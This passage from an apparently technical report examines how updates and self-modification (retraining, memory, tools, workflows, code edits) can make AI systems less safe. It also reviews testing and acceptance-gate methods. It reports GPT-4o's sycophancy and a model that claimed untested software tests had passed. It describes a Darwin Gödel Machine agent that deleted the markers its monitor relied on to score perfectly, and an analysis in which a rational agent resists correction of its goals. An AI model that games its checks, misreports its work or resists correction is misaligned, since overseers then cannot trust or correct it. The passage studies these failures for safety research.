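On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model mostly gave advice rather than acting on its own, but the case shows in unusual detail how a flawed update can pass its tests.

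OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

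Changes can pass separately and fail together even if their effects simply add up. Suppose that a model becomes unacceptable at a sycophancy score above 10, that the old version scores 5, and that each of three changes adds 2. Any one of them gives a score of 7, but all three give 11. OpenAI did test the combined model before release. It found the following:

- The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those that decided whether to release the model tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.
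- In an A/B trial, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about the change in tone.

OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because people tend to like agreement, and a trial that measures how much they like a model can reward excessive agreement instead of detecting it. In its first explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

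By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick patch, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce subtle updates and their known limitations, and let volunteers try some versions early. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns. The promise to act on testers' doubts matters more for faults nobody has identified yet, but it is harder to keep because vague doubts are easy to overrule when the measured results are good.

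### What each defence catches

*Change-impact analysis* comes before any testing. Engineers trace which components, requirements and pieces of evidence depend on the part they are changing, and decide what to check again. Some regulators approve plans for certain changes in advance. For the braking car in the first section, the analysis would show that a longer reaction time raises the minimum friction the car needs. It finds only dependencies that somebody has recorded or can work out. It helps little with a retrained network, because new training data can affect any output and engineers need to check everything again. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, warn that even a more reliable component can make a system worse if its specification does not match what the system needs from it.

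*Regression tests* run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases. They require few resources and detect flips directly. If none of 1,000 cases flips, the 3/n rule from earlier puts the 95% upper limit on the flip rate at 0.3% for cases like those in the collection. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes separate tests for each category of risk, with a review if any result falls below its limit, so that a gain in one category cannot hide a loss in another. Regression tests miss whatever nobody recorded or measured. For example, an image classifier can keep its accuracy on ordinary photographs while becoming easier to fool with altered ones. If a developer tries many candidate updates on the same cases, some will pass by luck, so a long series of changes needs stricter statistical rules.

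In *shadow running*, the new version receives live inputs alongside the old one, but only the old version controls the car. This reveals how the versions differ under current conditions, including conditions nobody thought to record, but not which version is right. In the example above, exactly one version is wrong in 5% of cases, so a million decisions would produce at least 50,000 disagreements that someone would have to sort, and the new version would be right in three in five of them. The method also cannot show what would have happened if the new version had been in control. If only the new version would have braked, the rest of the recording shows a drive in which the car never braked. Tesla's fault would have been hard to find this way, because two versions of the software that runs a chip cannot easily share that chip.

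*Staged release* lets the new version act, but only for a few users or vehicles at first. It can catch faults in interactions and physical effects that the earlier methods miss, if the faults are frequent and somebody reports them. Tesla received about one report for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report in the same two days, and a stage of 1,000 cars a 96% chance. Rarer faults take far longer to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 days of driving, a developer needs 30,000 days of driving, or about a month with 1,000 cars. Staging also misses slow harms, faults that users enjoy, and conditions such as snow that are absent where and when the trial runs. OpenAI's A/B trial, a kind of staged release, gave the wrong result.

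*Rollback* limits how long a fault can do harm, but it does not detect faults. Developers who build on another company's model may have no old version to return to. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five migrations from retired language models happened after the old model had stopped responding. Rolling back also causes regressions. In the worked example, it fixes the 2% of cases that the update broke but breaks the 3% that the update fixed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured regressions in six families of language models and likewise found that upgrading and downgrading have unequal effects. Rollback also reopens any security hole that the update closed.

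*Incremental verification* aims to reuse part of an earlier mathematical proof after a neural network is updated. Verifying a network means proving that it has some property for every input in a defined set, such as every version of a stop-sign photograph within a given range of brightness. A verifier usually splits the set into pieces until it can limit the network's outputs for each piece tightly enough to prove the property. After a small update, it can often reuse the same pieces or calculate how far the outputs could have moved. Suppose the old proof showed that the score for "stop sign" exceeds every other score by at least 0.8, and the update changes no score by more than 0.3. The gap can shrink by at most 0.6, so the network still recognises the sign by a margin of at least 0.2.

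Such a proof covers untested inputs, but only for properties that people can define precisely, and nobody can define "looks like a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. If the developer retrains the network from scratch, the scores may move by more than the margin, and the verifier has to start again. A proof about the networks also would not have covered Tesla's fault, which began in the link between the chips.

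### How much of the old record still counts

A developer who updates a car after millions of safe miles would like to count those miles as evidence that the new version is safe. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. However, the old miles should not all count in full, because bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

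Littlewood and colleagues work out what lies between. Let p_A be the chance that the old system fails when it has to act, p_B the same chance for the new one, and c the assessor's confidence that p_B is no greater than p_A. Suppose that p_A is known to be 0.001 and c is 90%. The assessor has assumed nothing about the remaining 10%, so in the worst case the new system always fails there:

average p_B ≤ c·p_A + (1 − c)·1 = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.1009

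Being 90% sure of an improvement therefore leaves a worst-case failure rate about 100 times the old one. But a system that always fails would fail its first test, so even a few tests change the result a great deal. Suppose now that the assessor is only 99% sure that p_A is at most 0.001. The doubts add up to 11%, and the worst case places all of this on some failure rate z. A system with that rate passes n tests with probability (1 − z)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the average after n passes is

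[0.11·z·(1 − z)ⁿ + 0.89·0.001·0.999ⁿ] / [0.11·(1 − z)ⁿ + 0.89·0.999ⁿ]

The worst z is high enough to do harm but low enough to leave a fair chance of passing the tests. For ten tests, it is just under 0.1.

| Tests passed without a failure | Worst-case average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

Without the old record, ten clean tests only set a 95% upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. That is a limit rather than an average, but the result clearly depends mostly on the old record. However, the old record cannot take the result below 0.001, because "no worse" allows the new system to be exactly as bad as the old one. To get a lower result, the assessor needs stronger grounds for trusting the old system. If there is an even chance that the old system has no faults, the result after 10,000 clean tests falls to 0.000037.

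Littlewood and colleagues also found a mistake that an assessor can make when certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. Starting with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one, then updating them with the new tests, is too optimistic, although it seems cautious. If the old system were very bad and the new one equally bad, the new one would soon fail a test, so a run of passes quickly rules that out. But the new system might instead be somewhat better than a very bad old one, and a mediocre system can pass many tests. In one of their examples, the beliefs about the old system follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 900, which averages about 0.001. After 100,000 clean tests, reusing that distribution gives an average failure rate of 0.0000089 for the new system. The worst case is 0.000026, about three times as high.

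Salako and colleagues show that a longer record for the old version reduces the number of clean tests the new version needs, but only up to a point. Beyond that point the number rises without limit, because none of the assumptions rules out a nearly perfect old version followed by a poor new one. In their model, if an assessor is 90% confident that each version meets its design target, raising the confidence in an improvement makes no difference until it exceeds 90%.

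All of this depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it. They call the numbers in their examples arbitrary. A developer could base a first estimate on how often similar updates have made systems worse. Confidence can be high when the update only adds an independent safety check, since the new system should then fail only where the old one did. It should be lower for a retrained network. A high c is still possible when there are negative flips, because c concerns the total failure rate, which falls in the worked example. But if the developer wants to reuse the old record for one particular danger, such as pedestrians at night, c has to refer to that danger alone, and the 2% of new failures might all involve it.

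## Systems that change themselves by learning, memory or self-editing

A system that learns from its own work may become a new version after every task, not only when its developer releases an update. It can adjust the parameters of its neural network, store notes in memory, write or download tools, rearrange its workflow (the sequence of steps and models that produces an answer), or edit its own program code. Only the first of these changes the network, so an engineer who checks only that the network matches the tested version will miss the other four.

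Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the first four routes with a single update rule. Let θ stand for the parts of the system that can change, namely its model, memory, tools and workflow. After task i,

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

where τᵢ is the system's experience, a record of the states and actions in that task, and rᵢ is the feedback, which may come from the environment or from the system's assessment of itself. The function f is whatever procedure turns these into the next version. Edited code fits the same rule if θ includes the code.

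Designers choose f to maximize total utility over many tasks. Utility usually means task performance, so safety counts only if someone includes it in the measure. If two versions solve the same tasks but one refuses fewer harmful requests, an f based purely on performance does not favor the safer one. The developer's tests apply to the initial version, θ₀, but after 100 tasks the system may have gone through 100 later versions.

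Shao and colleagues tested existing self-improving systems on each of the four routes. All the models they used date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Training that overwrites earlier training

When a network trains on a new task, it can lose abilities it learned earlier, because the old and new tasks use the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Further training on the new task alone moves w to 3, which cuts the new error from 4 to 0 and raises the old error from 0 to 4. Measuring error only on the new data would not reveal this loss, since those data contain no examples of the old task. Training on both tasks together would set w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real network has billions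 of parameters and can often do well on both tasks if it trains on both.

Including both is harder when the system chooses its own training data. In Absolute-Zero, one of the systems in the study, a single model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four such models, and all were less safe than the models they had started from. For the smallest general-purpose model, with 7 billion parameters, the share of safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5% on a test of 400 harmful requests and from 75.4% to 69.2% on a test of about 21,000. The first drop was only 18 responses and might be partly chance, but the second was about 1,300. When the team repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

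(Two of the starting models were "base" models, which developers release before the usual training in refusing harmful requests. They had less safety training to lose than an ordinary chatbot has.)

The clearest case of forgetting was SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. The test covered 140 cases and one agent. Because it measured only behaviour, it can't show whether the agent no longer recognised the danger or had learned to finish the task regardless.

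### Memory without any retraining

A system can also become less safe without any change to its neural network. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 50 ordinary software problems three times. After each round, the agent summarised the strategies that had worked. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these notes. The notes cut its refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

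The notes came from routine work, not from an attacker, but the test does not isolate their effect. Without the notes, the instructions described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant. The version with notes also encouraged it to learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks" and apply the same strategies. The fall in refusals could come from the notes, this encouragement, or the much longer prompt. Giving the agent the same instructions with irrelevant notes would help separate these explanations.

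The wording of the agent's instructions also appears to matter. When the team told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The memories had not changed, so the wording alone accounts for 12.5 percentage points, more than a quarter, of the original fall in refusals. The test covered only one model and 160 requests, and the exact figures may not carry over to other agents.

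In a second experiment, the researchers tested what agents infer from past successes, using 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw memories of three past successes and three past failures before it answered a new request. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no unsafe answers without these memories, but an average of 71.8% of their answers were unsafe with them. One medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing, a response that had earned good ratings before.

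The researchers had written the misleading memories on purpose, so the result shows that models will follow a misleading record, but not how often ordinary use produces one. To study that, the team simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

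Ten requests are too few for a precise rate, and the feedback in this kind of simulation depends on how the researchers instruct the simulated customer. Shao and colleagues print one set of instructions that gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone, so an agent that learns to lie from that customer is following its feedback correctly. Still, the sudden change matters for how often agents are tested. Monthly tests might catch a slow decline from retraining, but one misleading success can change a memory-based agent between two tests.

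### Tools that agents write or download

An agent can save a tool it has written and reuse it later. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each made up of a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and a similar one with a security risk. For example, a malicious archive can contain a file name that causes a tool that doesn't check file names to write outside the folder the user chose. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. The tool itself was vulnerable in about half of these cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

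This rate alone does not show that reusing tools is dangerous, because an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might make the same mistakes. The prompt also pushed the agents towards speed and success. It promised them rewards for creating helpful tools and a million dollars for a correct solution, but did not mention security.

In a more direct example of what reuse adds, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details, meaning names and phone numbers, from a customer database. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The tool had worked correctly on the customer database, but its list of personal details was an environment assumption that the agent hadn't recorded when it saved the tool.

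Agents can also take in malicious code when they build tools from downloaded projects. The team hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the samples, and the least cautious models refused 0.27%, or one sample each. But the prompt told the agents to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference. When a revised prompt asked them to assess safety and refuse unsafe projects, refusals rose to 69.0% for the most cautious model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, nearly a third of the malicious projects would still get through. A full assessment of the revised prompt would also need to measure how many clean projects it makes agents refuse.

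### A workflow that picks the least cautious answer

Changing how a system uses its models can matter as much as changing a model. AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, started with a single step in which the model Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on ordinary coding problems, it produced a workflow that generates three answers and selects the best. On the 160 malicious requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

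Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, even when the detail made them more harmful. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and that the selector prefers any attempt at the task to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

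0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so other causes probably contributed. But a selection step can remove most of a model's refusals without making the model less likely to refuse on any single attempt.

The researchers also tried inexpensive remedies:

| Route | Remedy | Measure | Original system | Changed system | With the remedy |
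|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Extra safety training afterwards | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Telling the agent to treat memories as references | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Telling the selection step to consider safety | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety training recovered nearly three quarters of what the model had lost, while each of the two instructions recovered about a quarter. In the experiment with misleading memories, a similar instruction lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities and having another model check it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

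### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Editing its own code is potentially the broadest way for a system to change itself, since code can define its tools, its workflow and how it uses memory. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of how well the rewritten system performs.

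Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
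4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same during each run, so the gains came from better code around it, such as a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agents with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%. The improved SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never practised, so its gains carried over to another test.

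Keeping weaker agents proved useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that rejected every score-lowering change would have rejected them. In a comparison where the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvement harder.

The Polyglot figures also show why a high score needs a second test. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full test. The full test was better evidence because it contained many tasks that had played no part in selecting the agent. Part of the difference is probably luck, since the top scorer among many agents on a small test is likely to be one that happened to suit those tasks.

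Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no evidence of harmful behaviour. However, the selection score measured coding ability, and one of the improvements was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. AFlow had adopted a similar method before its refusal rate fell. A separate test of refusals would be needed to show whether the same thing happened to these agents.

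### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Another experiment showed how self-editing can defeat a measurement. When its prompt was very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix the problem.

To detect invented tool calls, researchers had the agent's program insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent tried three tasks and received a score of up to 2. One agent scored 1.67 by improving how it detected and removed invented calls. Another scored 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The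 check could then no longer find invented calls, and the model could go on making them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not hide it. Hiding the check was not enough, because it relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A safer design would record tool use outside the code that the agent can edit. (The episode doesn't require any intention to deceive. A search that tries many changes and keeps the high-scoring ones will tend to find faults in the scoring.)

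In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive was fixed, and only the agents could change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two newer systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version before using it as a parent, but an agent that changes during a task may act on the change immediately.

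### Why an agent might accept a harmful change

None of these systems chose a new version by predicting how safely it would behave. A sufficiently capable agent might make such predictions, and one might expect it to reject any change that would stop it achieving its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true for an agent that can change either its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or its utility function (which scores each outcome). The answer depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow.

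- A *hedonistic* agent judges future outcomes by whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and assumes that it will keep following its current policy, whatever changes it makes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that a change will alter its later actions.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets utility from winning. It discovers a fault in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose, using invented numbers, it expects to win six of its next ten games, but after the change it would stop trying and win none.

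| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Rejects the change |

The hedonistic agent counts all ten games as perfect because they will get the top score under its new utility function. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after the change, so it sees no harm in the change and may make it by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it will lose and evaluates the losses with its current utility function.

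The formulas for an action's value show that the agents differ in the utility function they use, the policy they expect to follow, or both. Let u be the agent's current utility function, u′ the one it will have after the action, π its current policy and π′ its policy afterwards. With γ as a discount on later rewards and V as the value of what follows, the three agents maximise the expected value of:

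- hedonistic: u′(next outcome) + γ·V(later outcomes by future utility functions, under π)
- ignorant: u(next outcome) + γ·V(later outcomes by u, under π)
- realistic: u(next outcome) + γ·V(later outcomes by u, under π′)

Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with the best policy by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof considers each policy change in turn. If an agent that is still acting optimally considers a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, the new policy has a lower expected value than the current one, because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring. Adopting it would not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is acting optimally. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

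The theorem relies on demanding conditions. The agent must know how each change would affect its later behaviour, and must choose the best action given its beliefs. Its utility must depend on what happens in the world, not on whether it has modified itself, and its beliefs about the world must not depend on past modifications. Designers need not penalise self-modification, which is an advantage because a penalty might also block useful changes.

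The theorem also doesn't make the agent safe if its original goal is wrong. A realistic agent has a reason to resist when its designers try to correct its utility function, since the correction makes things worse by its current standard. If the designers want it to learn its goals gradually, it may prefer to stop learning and keep those it has. It may also turn off random exploration because exploring lowers its expected utility, even though it helps the agent discover mistakes in its picture of the world.

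Real language-model agents do not maximise a formula of this kind, but the coding agent with its notes resembles the ignorant agent. It saved strategies because they had helped with software problems, without predicting how they would affect its response to later requests for malicious code. The agent that removed the markers, by contrast, kept its goal of a high score but corrupted the evidence for whether it had met that goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result does not rule this out, since even a realistic chess agent might alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

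### Whisky and lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) includes two small tests, one of self-modification and one of a change in the environment. Both are gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves one square at a time on a board. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 50 for reaching the goal.

In the first game, the agent has to reach a gold coin, and a flask of whisky on the board is worth 5 points. An agent that drinks the whisky makes 90% of its later moves at random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent is meant to walk around the flask.

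The researchers trained a learning algorithm called Rainbow in two versions that differ in how they estimate the value of an action. Both add the immediate reward to a discounted estimate of what follows. One version uses Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next:

reward + γ · (highest value of any next action)

The other uses Sarsa, which takes the action that the agent actually chooses next, random moves included:

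reward + γ · (value of the actual next action)

The Q-learning version drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. To see why, suppose that the gold is six moves beyond the flask, that walking around the flask takes two extra moves, and that an agent that has drunk the whisky needs 40 moves on average to reach the gold. Without discounting, walking around is worth 50 − 8 = 42 points. Q-learning's estimate for drinking is 5 + 50 − 6 = 49, because it is calculated as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa's estimate approaches the true value, which is about 5 + 50 − 40 = 15.

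Q-learning makes much the same mistake here as Everitt's ignorant agent, since it judges a change by actions that the changed agent will not take. But Rainbow's failure depends on a particular setting. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if its estimates use the rewards from three actual steps instead of one, and that they chose one step to keep the contrast clear. They did not test a third algorithm, A2C, on this game because it does not explore by making random moves at a set rate, so the whisky would not have affected it.

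In the second game, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. After a million training steps, the researchers moved the bridge up or down by one square. Rainbow then scored an average of −72.5 and A2C −78.5, excluding the worst quarter of the training runs. An agent that never reached the goal or the lava would score −100. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the game ended.

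Like Sarsa, A2C learns from the behaviour it actually follows, but this did not help it with the moved bridge. The Sarsa agent could learn about the whisky because it drank it many times in training and experienced the results, whereas no agent in the lava game saw the bridge in its new place during training. The difference therefore depends more on whether training included the consequences of the change than on whether the change was inside or outside the agent. If the whisky had first appeared after training, Sarsa would have had no reason to avoid it either. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could cope with the moved bridge by sensing the lava and steering around it, or by choosing a route that keeps as far from the lava as possible.

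Researchers now give these games to language models, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). Unlike the 2017 agents, a language model has probably read about the effects of whisky. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) removes this clue by calling the flask an "item" worth 5 points and leaving out its effect on later moves, so the agent must learn of the danger by experience. It also uses versions set in realistic work, such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance, where learning by trial and error could do much more harm.

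## Deciding which self-made changes to accept

An acceptance gate is a rule for adopting or rejecting a proposed change to a system. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine works on its task while one part of its program searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be more useful than continuing unchanged, even counting the chance that it would find a better rewrite later. This gate never accepts a harmful change, as long as the premises of the machine's proofs are true.

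Such proofs are rarely available. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that uncertainty alone does not rule out a proof, because a proof can be about probabilities. But the proof has to start from a mathematical model of the system and its tasks, which is hard to get. Proving that a new note in memory will help a coding agent, for example, would require describing the tasks the agent will meet and how a network with billions of parameters will respond to the note in each of them, which nobody can do. The description of the tasks would also be an environment assumption, so even a valid proof would guarantee nothing if the tasks turned out differently.

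### Why one good test is not enough

In practice, gates rely on tests, and a test that is good enough for one decision can be dangerous when a system uses it repeatedly. Suppose each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing. If a system proposes 50 harmful changes and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The damage can also last, because the system builds later changes on the ones it has accepted.

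Many systems use a weaker rule, the greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the score on a set of test tasks. A change that fixes 10% of tasks and breaks 15% lowers the true score by five points, but on 40 tasks picked at random, the changed system will still beat the old one about 21% of the time. Out of fifty such changes, the gate would accept about ten.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) raises a second problem, that systems usually reuse their test tasks. A system that learns which tasks it failed will propose changes that fix those failures, so testing the changes on the same tasks makes them look better than they are.

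### One error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test, and they limit the chance of a mistake over the whole run instead of in each round. The developer chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives the k-th test a share α_k of it. That share is the highest chance the test may have of accepting a change that brings no improvement. One way to divide the budget is

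α_k = δ / (k·(k + 1))

With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/(k·(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so in the sum nearly everything cancels. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(any mistake) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

This holds even if the rounds influence one another, as they do when each change builds on the last. However, each test must be valid for a candidate that the system chose with full knowledge of earlier results. The simplest way to ensure this is to freeze the candidate before drawing new test tasks. The measure of success must also stay the same throughout.

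The system must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of its budget it has used. The agent that removed the markers for invented tool calls broke a condition like this. Restarting the program and counting the tests from one again also breaks it, though less obviously.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier that repeatedly proposed new settings for its own training. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test images that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right, so the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 percentage points on the data used to select it. On the confirmation test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, and the gate rejected it. A greedy gate that looked only at the first of those results would have accepted it. (The mistake would have been harmless here, since a later audit found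 almost no difference between the two versions.)

This was a single run with two decisions. Wu and colleagues measured error rates in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. In one simulation, a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, and they ran this 2,000 times. A gate that checked each change on only eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The gate with an error budget never did, and its final success rate was about two points higher, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test without a shared budget also made no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons than the gate with the budget.

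In four other simulations, the shared budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and the systems with the budget improved less. The theorem gives a guarantee that separate tests lack, but these experiments do not show that the guarantee makes systems perform better.

A strict gate also rejects good changes. Suppose a changed system wins 55% of its comparisons with the old one, and the gate can make at most 512 comparisons. At the 5% level, Wu and colleagues' test accepts the change 28.7% of the time. At the level left for the tenth attempt, their test accepts it 4.6% of the time, and no test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time with that much data.

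Over a very long run, the gate may stop accepting anything. Suppose that no test result is more than Λ times as likely for a good change as for a useless one. The chance of accepting a good change in round k is then at most Λ·α_k, and the expected number of acceptances over all rounds is at most Λ·δ. If Λ is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the expected number is at most 50, however long the system runs. The system can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence per round as time goes on, but each improvement then takes more resources than the last.

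### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues accept that some mistakes will happen and limit their share. Their gate is called TRUST, for Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing. The developer first chooses a tolerance ε, and a change is unacceptable if it lowers the true score by ε or more. The false evolution rate is the expected value of

(unacceptable changes accepted) / (all changes accepted)

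and counts as zero in a run with no acceptances. TRUST keeps this rate below a budget q.

To judge a change, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps an evidence score M, which starts at 1. On each task, let D be the new version's score minus the old version's, which lies between −1 and 1. The gate converts D to Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies M by

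1 + η·(Y − u)/u, where u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζ·β

Here η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a single task affects the score. The product ζ·β corrects for reused tasks, with ζ as the chance that the task has appeared in an earlier test and β as the size of the correction. For new tasks, with ε at 0.10 and η at 0.5, the multipliers are:

| Result on the task | Y | M is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new version is right | 1 | 1.61 |
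| Both are right, or both wrong | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Only the old version is right | 0 | 0.50 |

Ten wins in a row would raise M from 1 to about 118. Draws raise it slightly, because a change that makes no difference is not unacceptably worse.

If the change is unacceptable, Y is at most u on average, so the multiplier is at most 1 on average and M does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In the same way, M has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α if the change is unacceptable. The gate accepts a change as soon as M reaches 1/α, so an unacceptable change has a chance of at most α of being accepted.

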